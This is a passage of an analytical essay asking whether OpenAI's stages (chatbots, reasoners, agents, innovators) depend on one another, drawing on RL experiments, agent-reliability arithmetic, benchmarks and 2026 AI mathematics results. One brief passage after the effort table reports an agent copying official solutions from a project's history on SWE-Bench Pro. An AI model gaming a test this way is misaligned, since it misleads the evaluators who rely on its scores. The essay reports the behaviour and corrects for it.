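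There is no fixed threshold for the initial success rate, though. On a single AIME problem, another Qwen model started with a 3.9 percent chance of success, slightly better than Qwen2-7B's chance of producing the film quotation, but reached only 10 percent with training. When the researchers gave partial credit for reaching any of five steps in the solution, the same model reached 92 percent. Frequent rewards can make up for a low initial success rate. But the researchers needed to know the solution in advance and used a second language model to judge the steps, which would be hard to do for every problem a general reasoner might face. Even with partial credit, a program writing random text would earn no reward.

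### Is the prerequisite conversation or pretraining?

All this shows that a reasoner needs a good starting point, not that it needs to be a chatbot first. DeepSeek tested whether the chatbot stage is necessary with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). Developers usually show a pretrained model many examples of good answers before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this step and applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, which had 671 billion parameters and had been trained only to predict text.

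The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer. Automatic checks rewarded the model for a correct result, such as the right number or a program that passed its tests, and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. They didn't reward any particular way of reasoning. The model's average AIME score rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent, and to 86.7 percent when the most common of 16 answers to each problem counted. Its answers also became much longer as it began checking its work and trying alternatives. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the work, lists DeepSeek's original, lower score of 71.0 percent, and a 7-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi that reached 56.4 percent after the same kind of training.

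R1-Zero was a much better reasoner than chatbot. It mixed English and Chinese in the same answer and scored 46.6 on a test of following precise instructions. The finished R1, which DeepSeek had also trained on conversation, scored 83.3. But R1-Zero beat R1 on graduate-level science questions, by 75.8 to 71.5, and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, by 88.1 to 78.8. DeepSeek's first step towards making the model conversational set back its reasoning. Its instruction-following score rose to 71.7, but its score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, fell to 59.0 before further training restored it. Guo and colleagues attributed the drop to the small number of conversational examples they had used.

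Reasoners therefore require pretraining, but not training in conversation. R1-Zero did have some exposure to conversation, however. Its prompt described an exchange between a user and an assistant, and DeepSeek found that the web pages in its pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it didn't include them deliberately, but R1-Zero may have learned something from earlier chatbots.

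A smaller experiment suggests that gains in reasoning depend more on the text a model was trained on than on its conversational skill. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied reinforcement learning to a one-billion-parameter model at various points during pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens of text, the model couldn't reliably follow an instruction to answer a question, but reinforcement learning still raised its score on grade-school mathematics problems from about 2 to about 18 percent. Some runs from such early points failed completely. After 10 billion tokens, going straight to reinforcement learning worked as well as training the model on written solutions first. The gains were weaker on harder problems, where an extra 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning helped more than making the model four times as large.

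Chatbots may have come first because they are easier to make from a pretrained model. Brown said the work leading to o1 took years and much of it failed. DeepSeek's training gives a rough idea of the difference in effort. R1-Zero took 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, whereas the last stage of R1's training took 1,700 and used rewards for pleasing people only in the final 400. Over those 1,700 steps, R1's score on a test of open-ended requests rose from 62.1 to 87.6. The comparison is loose, because R1 had already learned from many written examples before that stage, but it fits an order based on difficulty better than one in which reasoners require chatbots.

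Placing chatbots before reasoners seems easier to justify under some wordings of Level 1 than others. Pretraining is a way of building a system, while the levels describe what systems can do, and the ability that pretraining provides is a broad command of written language. The unpublished paper's definition requires fluent language and a beginner's competence at many tasks. A system that met it could well be a prerequisite for a general reasoner, but a polite and helpful chatbot is not one.

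### How much reasoning the pretrained model already has

If a pretrained model must sometimes solve a problem before reinforcement learning can help, it may already be a reasoner of sorts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes this as a prominent view. The main evidence for it is that reasoning models beat the models they came from when each gets a few attempts at a problem, but the originals often catch up when both get many. A model with a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt has about a 92 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. On this view, reinforcement learning makes occasional successes dependable, and the step from Level 1 to Level 2 is more a gain in reliability than a new ability.

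Recent experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can do more than that. Bansal and colleagues found that applying it directly to a pretrained model improved results even with 32 attempts per problem. The improvement disappeared only when they first trained the model on written solutions. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found the largest gains where pretraining had included only a little difficult material, so that the model had something to build on and room to improve. Both results still make pretraining necessary, but they also imply a real difference between a pretrained model and a reasoner.

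### Systems that reasoned without conversation

Computers solved hard problems long before they could hold a conversation. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, more than six years before ChatGPT, and Brown argued that it depended on a form of reasoning. It took about 30 seconds per move, and was noticeably worse than the best humans when it had to move instantly. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without human games or a language model.

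AlphaZero could learn from scratch because board games have a limited number of legal moves and even random play produces useful feedback. In Go, somebody wins even when both players move at random, so there is something to learn from the first game. But in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) write that learning from experience alone is "not yet practical" for reasoning in language models, because they have so many possible outputs and a random start earns almost no reward.

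Shen and colleagues also built chess models that fall somewhere between AlphaZero and a chatbot. The models used the design of a language model and were pretrained on human games, but their vocabulary had only 81 tokens, which encoded chess moves. They wrote out possible continuations before choosing a move, so they had a chain of thought that contained no ordinary language. Models that predicted human moves better before reinforcement learning also did better after it. Pretraining can evidently help a reasoner even when the data contains no conversation or prose.

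DeepMind's mathematics programs drew on language models to different degrees. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, which solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. It combined a language model with a program that works out logical consequences, but the language model was trained from scratch on millions of computer-generated theorems and proofs, not on human writing. AlphaProof relied more on human text. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an AlphaZero-inspired program that proves theorems in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. DeepMind said in its July 2024 announcement that AlphaProof coupled AlphaZero's algorithm with a pretrained language model, and that a version of its Gemini model had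 translated problems into Lean for AlphaProof to practise on.

None of these systems could chat, so if they count as reasoners, the claim that every reasoner is also a chatbot is false. OpenAI can exclude them as too narrow, because its ladder measures progress towards artificial *general* intelligence. Brown made a similar distinction when he explained that AlphaGo's method of searching through moves didn't work for poker, whereas o1's method of thinking for longer applied to many fields.

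Excluding narrow systems preserves the order but weakens the claim. If a system must accept almost any problem to count as general, and people describe most problems in words, then a reasoner needs language almost by definition. It may still converse poorly, as R1-Zero did. The language requirement is practical rather than logical, since a future system might learn general reasoning from video or from acting in the world. Text is the most convenient general interface developers have found so far.

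### What the Level 2 definition requires

The fullest public wording of Level 2 is Bloomberg's, which Fortune (2024) repeated. It describes systems that can solve "basic" problems as well as a person with a doctorate working without tools. OpenAI hasn't explained the wording, so the role of each part is a matter of interpretation.

The word "basic" appears to exclude research. Most people earn a doctorate by spending years on a question nobody has answered, but such work belongs at Level 4. Level 2 problems are closer to exam questions, which have known answers and take minutes or hours. They also suit reinforcement learning, because a computer can often check the answer.

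"Doctorate" sets a level of knowledge without specifying a subject. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer a set of difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and o1 outscored them. It scored 92.8 percent in physics but only 64.7 percent in chemistry. Few people have doctorates in both, so a system could beat any one person across all the sciences combined and still lose to a specialist in each. OpenAI warned that the result didn't make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve.

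Level 2's "no tools" condition applies to the person, but a fair comparison would also take tools away from the AI. A language model without tools can only write text. It needs a tool to turn that text into an action, such as searching the web, running a program or sending an email, and Level 3 systems are agents, which are defined by taking actions. A system working under Level 2 conditions therefore can't show that it has reached Level 3, however well it reasons. The two levels differ by definition, but this doesn't establish their order, because an agent with plenty of tools might still reason badly.

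The first reasoners fitted the definition closely. Metz (2024) reported that o1 could not browse the web or accept uploaded files at launch, and DeepSeek-R1 couldn't use a search engine or even a calculator. Both companies treated this as a temporary shortcoming. DeepSeek expected to fix it in the next version, since reinforcement learning with tools wouldn't be hard to set up. By May 2026, *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) had described a complete recipe for training models to use tools while they reason. A model that runs a short calculation halfway through its chain of thought has taken an action, so it meets the chart's wording for Level 3, but it is still far from working for several days on a user's behalf.

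## Why do agents come after reasoners?

The link from reasoners to agents is the only one between neighbouring levels that OpenAI's leaders have stated outright. At the T-Mobile event in September 2024, Altman said the most exciting thing about Level 2 was that "it enables level three relatively quickly", according to Axios. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path* (McKay, 2024) paraphrases the same remark, describing Level 2 as a springboard to Level 3. At DevDay about two weeks later, Altman said the "one next step" was to make o1 "very agent like", which he expected OpenAI to do in the not distant future.

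In the same session, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, credited o1 and its successors with making agents possible, according to a transcript from the podcast Latent Space. He said a model could finally reason, so it could break a hard problem into simpler ones and act on them. He expected 2025 to be the big year for agents.

"Enables" is weaker than "requires", because reasoning could improve agents without being necessary for them. Weil's "finally" goes further, because it implies that agents weren't possible without reasoning. Neither man offered evidence in these remarks or said how much reasoning an agent needs.

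Weil's reason concerns planning, but outsiders have developed a separate argument about reliability. Weil made a related point about building products in general at OpenAI. He said his team often doesn't know whether a new capability will be 90 or 99 percent accurate, and that the difference changes what kind of product they can build. That difference matters most for agents.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

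An agent works in steps. In each one, the model reads the current state of the task and chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. A program carries out the action, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one error ruins the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*^*n*.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
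|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | about 0% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The last column comes from solving *p*^*n* = 0.5, which gives *n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors can complete tasks about ten times as long. Cutting the error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises an agent's success rate on a 100-step job from 37 to 90 percent. Someone who asks a chatbot 100 unrelated questions would hardly notice the same improvement, because the average number of good answers would rise only from 99 to 99.9.

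*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives the general formula, in which an agent with accuracy *p* per step can complete tasks of up to ln *s* / ln *p* steps with success rate *s*. If a user wants an 80 percent success rate rather than 50 percent, an agent with 99 percent accuracy per step can be trusted for only 22 steps.

Level 3 requires several days of work. An agent that takes one action a minute for three days takes 4,320 steps. It would need to get about 99.984 percent of them right to finish half the time, and about 99.998 percent to finish nine times in ten. The commentator in *OpenAI: ‘We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning’* set a similar standard when he said he wouldn't trust an o1 agent with his credit card unless it was 99.99 percent accurate.

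People rarely work that accurately either, but they notice mistakes and fix them. Suppose an agent gets 99 percent of its steps right at the first attempt and repairs nine in ten of its errors. An error then remains after 0.1 percent of its steps (0.01 × 0.1), so it can complete 693 steps half the time, the same as with 99.9 percent accuracy and no repairs. To complete 4,320 steps half the time, it would have to repair about 98.4 percent of its errors. In practice, repairs take extra steps, and some errors, such as an email sent to the wrong customer, can't be repaired.

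Reasoning may therefore help in two ways, since a model that works through each decision may make fewer errors and one that checks its work may catch more of them. OpenAI trained o1 to recognize and correct its mistakes, and the same commentator thought self-correction would be crucial for agents. But OpenAI's leaders didn't present the argument in this form, so the link between that training and the arithmetic is a reconstruction.

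### Where independence fails

Real errors aren't independent, so an agent can do better or worse than the formula predicts. METR defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, and GPT-5's was a little over two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

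If every attempt had been a coin toss, far more of the results would have been mixed, because six attempts at a task, METR's usual number, would all turn out the same way only about 3 percent of the time. Many of an agent's failures therefore seem to come from particular tasks that it can't do however many times it tries, rather than from an equal chance of error at every step. A job lasting several days is likely to include at least one difficult step, so Weil's point about hard problems may matter as much as the compounding of small errors.

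Errors can also cause further errors. An agent that misreads a customer's address may do every later step correctly and still send deliveries to the wrong town. But the environment sometimes reveals a mistake. A coding agent can run a test, see it fail and fix an error it hadn't noticed before.

### Long tasks with and without thinking

Sinha and colleagues tested how well language models carry out a plan when they don't have to do any planning themselves. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models worked without "thinking", the developers' term for writing a long chain of thought before answering.

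All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. The best, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, still fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. At a steady 99 percent accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns, so the models must have become less accurate as they went along.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers a model's history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, performed well with a long history if it was correct, but they also did worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of its input, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

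With thinking on, Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 even if every earlier answer was wrong. This is good evidence that reasoning can stop errors from multiplying, but the cause is uncertain. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for a correct result rather than a likely continuation. The models may also have benefited from starting each turn afresh, since they received none of their earlier thinking and rarely referred back to their earlier answers. Removing old turns also helped models that didn't use thinking, so developers can get some of the benefit by controlling what an agent sees.

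The researchers then gave the models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Kimi K2 could get past six words when answering directly. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432, and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Developers have since released stronger models, but the contrast between V3 and R1 is more informative than the highest score because the two were built on the same base model.

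A few lines of code could add up a list of any length without error. An agent that can write and run code could therefore avoid most of this difficulty, though it would still have to decide what to run. Sinha and colleagues accept that success at their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including simulated household chores and online shopping.

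### When reasoning gets in the way

An agent can spend too much effort reasoning when it should be gathering information from its environment. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this in about 4,000 attempts by 19 models to fix real software problems. A separate language model scored each attempt from 0 to 10 for overthinking, without being shown whether the attempt had succeeded. Agents scored high if they kept planning instead of acting, issued several actions that depended on one another without waiting for the results, or gave up because they predicted failure. Four human experts scored a sample of 20 attempts, and their scores closely matched the model's.

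Models with higher overthinking scores solved fewer problems, and reasoning models averaged 3.5 on the scale, compared with 2.2 for other models. However, the study's direct comparison suggests that reasoning itself doesn't harm agents. OpenAI's o1 solved 29.1 percent of the problems at high reasoning effort and 21.0 percent at low effort, and it overthought slightly less at high effort. Failure may also cause some of the overthinking, since Cuadron and colleagues suspected that models fall back on their own reasoning after repeated failures.

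The way o1 requested actions made a larger difference. When it called tools through its built-in format instead of describing its actions in ordinary text, its success rate at high effort rose from 29.1 to 47.7 percent and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. A reasoner evidently needs more than reasoning to become a good agent, even if the step from one to the other is small.

Later experiments show how thinking can take the place of action. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an agent that did a calculation in its chain of thought and got it wrong. Without thinking, it would have run code instead. In another case from the paper, the agent decided that it couldn't access an online document and never tried to open it.

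The effect of thinking on agents depends on the task. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026), thinking improved perception and planning in simulated physical environments but made two models worse at precise actions such as navigation. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) tested agents that deal with users and found no consistent benefit from forcing them to think before every step.

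The effect of extra thinking can also change from one model to the next. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tested agents on improving other language models, in runs lasting hours. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best at medium effort. High effort used almost twice as many tokens, so the agent had to compress its record of the work more often, which probably explains the lower scores. Its successor, GPT-5.3 Codex, did better at high effort, despite using 2.8 times as many tokens.

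### The same agent with reasoning switched off

The most useful comparison keeps the model, tools and tasks the same and changes only the amount of thinking. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) does this with eight recent models, seven of which let users switch thinking off. The table shows the percentage of problems each of the seven solved with thinking off and at the highest setting tested. The models answered the AIME problems without tools. The other two tests are for agents. Terminal-Bench has 89 jobs done by typing commands into a computer, and the SWE-Bench Pro sample has 44 repairs to large software projects.

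| Model | AIME, off → highest | Terminal-Bench, off → highest | SWE-Bench Pro, off → highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 25.3 → 96.7 | 39.3 → 70.8 | 40.9 → 56.8 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 7.3 → 97.0 | 60.7 → 74.2 | 52.3 → 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 55.3 → 99.7 | 66.3 → 82.0 | 43.2 → 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7 → 97.3 | 75.3 → 75.3 | 50.0 → 50.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.0 → 90.7 | 58.4 → 71.9 | 50.0 → 43.2 |
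| Inkling | 25.7 → 94.3 | 42.7 → 37.1 | 43.2 → 54.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.0 → 95.3 | 65.2 → 69.7 | 56.8 → 72.7 |

The SWE-Bench Pro figures come from a corrected version of the test. In the original, agents could find the official solution in the project's history, and GPT-5.6-sol looked at it in 75 percent of tasks at its highest effort setting and 16 percent at low effort. Without the correction, some of the apparent gain from more thinking would have come from copying the solution.

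Thinking raised every model's mathematics score, with a median gain of about 45 percentage points. The median gain was about 14 points on Terminal-Bench and 11 on SWE-Bench Pro, and in four of the fourteen agent comparisons thinking made no difference or lowered the score. Each agent attempted each task only once per setting, so small differences could easily be chance. But the general pattern strongly suggests that an agent can work without a chain of thought, since Claude Sonnet 5 completed three-quarters of the Terminal-Bench tasks with thinking off.

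Agents may need less thinking because they can act instead. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every thinking setting, the agent called the model an average of 21.5 times with thinking off and 5.4 times at low effort. With thinking off, it apparently found out by trial what it might otherwise have worked out in advance. The extra calls made the agent more than four times as expensive to run.

*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) is further evidence that action can replace some thinking. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle requires inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. A model solved 15.5 percent of the puzzles when it answered directly and 30 percent when asked for a chain of thought. An agent that divided the work into roles and tested its ideas by running code solved 57.5 percent, and still solved 51.75 percent without its scratchpad for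 thinking. On these puzzles, acting improved reasoning more than written reasoning improved the agent, the reverse of the dependency Altman described.

In a cybersecurity test, *CT0* (2026) found that thinking made almost no difference on individual subtasks. The model alias3-max completed 97 of 171 with thinking and 96 without, and Mistral Large 4 completed 93 either way. But alias3-max finished 17 of the 40 full challenges with thinking and 13 without. This fits the idea that reasoning matters more over a whole job than in its separate parts, but the evidence is one run of one model, and Mistral Large 4 finished 14 challenges with or without thinking.

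Better evidence for that idea comes from DeepSWE, a test of longer software tasks that Sun and colleagues also analysed. It has 113 tasks, with four recorded attempts at each setting, which they used to estimate how often an agent would succeed if it could try again after a failure. Between low and very high effort, the estimate rose from 2.8 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5.6-luna and from 59.6 to 79.9 percent for the stronger GPT-5.6-sol. Both models gained much less on Terminal-Bench between the same settings. The tasks differ in more than length, but the reliability argument would predict this result. Keeping earlier thinking available throughout a task may also help. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report by the developer of those models, found consistent gains from this, especially in software engineering and long web searches.

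None of these experiments shows what an agent could do if nobody had trained it to reason. Switching off a model's chain of thought doesn't remove what it learned from reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 5 may choose sensible actions with thinking off partly because its developers trained it with thinking on.

### Agents that came before reasoners

Agents built on language models are older than o1. In 2021, OpenAI introduced WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, follow links and collect quotations to answer a question. ReAct, a method that researchers from Princeton and Google published in 2022, had a model alternate between writing a thought and taking an action. In 2023, an open-source program called AutoGPT used GPT-4 to divide a user's goal into smaller tasks and carry them out in a loop. If agents are simply "systems that can take actions", as in the chart OpenAI showed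 its staff, Level 3 came before Level 2. OpenAI's earlier game-playing programs also took actions, without using language.

These systems are evidence against a strict order, but they still needed some reasoning. ReAct used short chains of thought from a model that had not gone through o1's training, and AutoGPT needed GPT-4 to do some planning to work at all. This reasoning did not have to reach the "human-level problem-solving" that the chart puts at Level 2.

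Genie, a software agent from the start-up Cosine, is a closer rival to o1. Cosine made it by training GPT-4o further, and at the time of DevDay it outscored o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. A specialized agent could therefore beat OpenAI's new general reasoner at practical work. But Cosine's founder, Alistair Pullen, told Latent Space that much of the effort had gone into examples of how a software engineer reasons, and he described Cosine as "a reasoning company". When his team replaced some of those examples with reasoning from o1, Genie improved.

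Manheim's point that people act competently for others without doctoral-level reasoning also applies here. Level 2 concerns the hardest problems a system can solve, while the reliability argument depends on how rarely it fails at easy ones. A system can have one ability without the other, as Sinha and colleagues found with models that could do one addition almost perfectly but not fifteen in a row.

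### A prerequisite or an enabler?

The evidence supports Altman's claim that reasoning enables agents. It makes them more capable and probably lets them work for longer, but agents can take actions without Level 2 reasoning. It is harder to say whether they need it to take actions over several days, as Level 3 requires in Bloomberg's fuller wording. The early agents do not show that it is unnecessary, because nobody could rely on them for that long.

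Today's agents come much closer. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary account of METR's results as of October 2026, the strongest models could probably succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert 16 hours or more. For an 80 percent success rate, the task length dropped to three to four hours. An agent that finishes two days' work on half its attempts might be very useful to an employer if someone can quickly check the result, but it would be a poor choice for running a payroll unattended.

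Even these figures are weak evidence of how agents handle several days of continuous work, because they measure how long tasks take a person, and agents usually work several times faster. METR also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. After METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, only 31 tasks in it took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

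The gap between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons is uncertain too. If errors were independent and equally likely throughout a task, the 50 percent horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80 percent horizon. Metavert's figures imply a ratio of at least four. But METR (2026) found in March that other reasonable ways of fitting the data could lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and double their 80 percent horizons. That would be enough to bring the ratio below three, so the gap can't show whether agents fail mostly because errors accumulate or because they can't do some tasks at all.

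The leading developers now train the models behind their agents to reason, so it is difficult to know whether agents could have been built without that training. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a chatbot era, a "thinking" era and then a move to persistent agents. This sequence matches OpenAI's order but can't show that reasoning was necessary for agents.

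A fairer test would compare two copies of a pretrained model. Developers would train one on reasoning problems before teaching it to act, and train the other only on long practical jobs, rewarding it for finishing them. If the second copy became as dependable as the first, agents would not need a separate reasoning stage. The second copy might still learn to reason during this training, as R1-Zero did when DeepSeek rewarded its answers rather than any particular way of reasoning, and Levels 2 and 3 would then arrive together.

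## Why do innovators come after agents?

OpenAI has given no explicit reason for putting innovators after agents. Altman came closest in his November 2024 interview with Y Combinator, when he compared a Level 4 innovator to a scientist who explores a poorly understood phenomenon for a long time and eventually figures it out. Much of what such a scientist does is the work of an agent, which suggests that innovators come later because they need agents' abilities, although Altman didn't say so.

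### What Altman's scientist has to do

Suppose a scientist wants to know why a new kind of battery loses its charge too quickly. The scientist picks a possible cause, such as the liquid inside breaking down, then runs a test, reads the result and revises the idea if the result doesn't fit. The first few ideas will probably be wrong, so the work can take weeks or months, and the scientist has to keep track of what has already failed. An agent goes through the same cycle of acting, taking in the result and choosing the next action. Small errors matter in both cases because they can misdirect later steps, as when one misread measurement sends the next month's work in the wrong direction.

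A reasoner that can only write text could suggest the tests, but a person would have to do part of the innovator's job by running them and reporting back. On this reading, agents are a prerequisite for innovators. An innovator must also find the question, as Altman's scientist does, which Level 3 doesn't include because the user chooses an agent's job. The argument depends on Altman's demanding wording, because a reasoner could meet the chart's looser wording without acting at all.

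Altman had expected this step to be much harder than the one before it and to need new ideas, until demonstrations such as Camfer's airfoil changed his mind. Earlier in the interview he had called o1 very smart on "a closed-end, well-defined task in a certain area", and the airfoil was a task of that kind, with a clear goal and a way to score every design by its lift.

The improvement in the demonstration came from letting an existing reasoner use a tool and try again. This is evidence that useful innovation may not need new ideas in AI, but not that it can happen without action. Search systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve use a similar loop, in which language models propose changes to a program and an automatic test scores each version. Neither the demonstration nor these systems are much like investigating a poorly understood phenomenon, where researchers may not know in advance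 what to measure.

### A discovery by thinking alone

In mathematics, a system may not need to act on anything outside its own chain of thought. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about *n*^(1 + C/log log *n*) pairs, where C is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model constructed arrangements, for arbitrarily large *n*, with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, later showed that δ can be 0.014.

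The model had very little help. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics or guided through possible proof strategies by a surrounding program. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems that included this one. Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a companion paper by nine mathematicians, says that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot". People then worked with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the explanation. One of the nine, Timothy Gowers, wrote that no human had intervened once the model had the problem. But people did choose the problem and check the answer. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) credits Lijie Chen with using the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney with verifying the proof.

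On this account, the model worked as a reasoner, but its chain of thought included much of what Altman's scientist does. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, noted that it spent most of its thoughts trying to build a counterexample. It went quickly through a vast range of ideas and became methodical when it reached the crucial one. Its experiments were calculations it could do in writing, so it could test and revise ideas without tools.

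The model's crucial idea was to replace the number system behind Erdős's grid with an endless sequence of increasingly complicated ones. The grid comes from the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Sawin explained that the most natural generalization, using one other number system instead, just gives Erdős's result again, so mathematicians had no sign that the choice of system mattered. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly tried to build a counterexample and failed, had thought of using a sequence of systems but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. He suggested that AI may have an edge because it can explore such approaches for longer without getting overwhelmed. The work took persistence, as laboratory research does, but in the form of a long chain of thought.

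Mathematicians disagreed about how inventive the model had been. Shankar thought it had shown that current AI can have "original ingenious ideas". Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, was more modest, telling Scientific American that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new that nobody saw coming (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*). Melanie Matchett Wood argued that the companion paper's experts could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the AI's. But without the AI's proof, nobody would have had a particular reason to bring them together to look for one.

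Gowers proposed a rough measure of a discovery's difficulty, based on the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits to write down and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is about 2^*k* + *t*, because an expert without the hints could try all 2^*k* possibilities. He guessed that this discovery needed only a few short hints, such as looking for a counterexample and trying a sequence of number systems. He was relieved that the model hadn't proved the conjecture, since he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He also bet that AI would soon solve problems that were harder to explain away.

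On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 78 of the results, or 21 percent, were counterexamples. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result, which is too little to pay for thousands of agents. If solving a well-known open problem makes a system an innovator, the unit distance model was an innovator that didn't need to be an agent.

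### Proofs that took thousands of agents

Some problems have taken far more than one chain of thought. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. Its system proved that they can, by showing that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents working at once, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message one another. By the time they reached the solution, about 88 hours after the first agents started, they had written about 130 billion tokens. Leech and colleagues estimated that an average result in the October release took 1 to 20 million tokens, so Navier–Stokes took at least 6,500 times as many.

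These agents did more on their own than a chatbot answering questions, but people steered them during the search in a way nobody reported for the unit distance problem. OpenAI's researchers gave some groups the versions of the problem that called for a proof and others the versions that called for a disproof. After nearly 100 agents solved a similar problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. Later they used Codex to collect each group's most useful insights and shared them with the other groups. The agents did the mathematics, but people made several of the decisions a scientist makes about what to try next.

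Even the decision to try the problem came from people. OpenAI started work after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It thought it unlikely, but couldn't rule out, that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. That uncertainty affects who deserves credit, but not the validity of the computer check of the proof.

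Organizing agents can also partly make up for a weaker reasoner. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that ran many agents on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model. Its developers gave it the unit distance problem after OpenAI had solved it, and switched off its internet access. Over 15 rounds, the system carried forward partial results, objections and failed attempts, and used them to choose what to try next. It reached the central structure of OpenAI's solution in a 22-page draft. Agency was therefore an aid but not a prerequisite for this discovery, since a stronger reasoner had made it without agency.

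OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture relies on a new auxiliary differential equation, so Bubeck's description of the May result as a skilful use of existing tools may not fit it. The conjecture, from 1991, concerns waves and implies that their most extreme focusing must be brief. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026), the model produced its proof on 18 October 2026, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean was ready the next day. The proof holds in every dimension and also settles two other major conjectures, Kakeya and Stein's restriction conjecture.

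The report doesn't mention how many agents worked on the proof, how long they took or what people contributed. It is therefore strong evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, but not of whether such work requires an agent. The speed of the Lean version shows how quickly a result can be checked when nobody has to wait for an experiment.

### Evidence that someone has to gather

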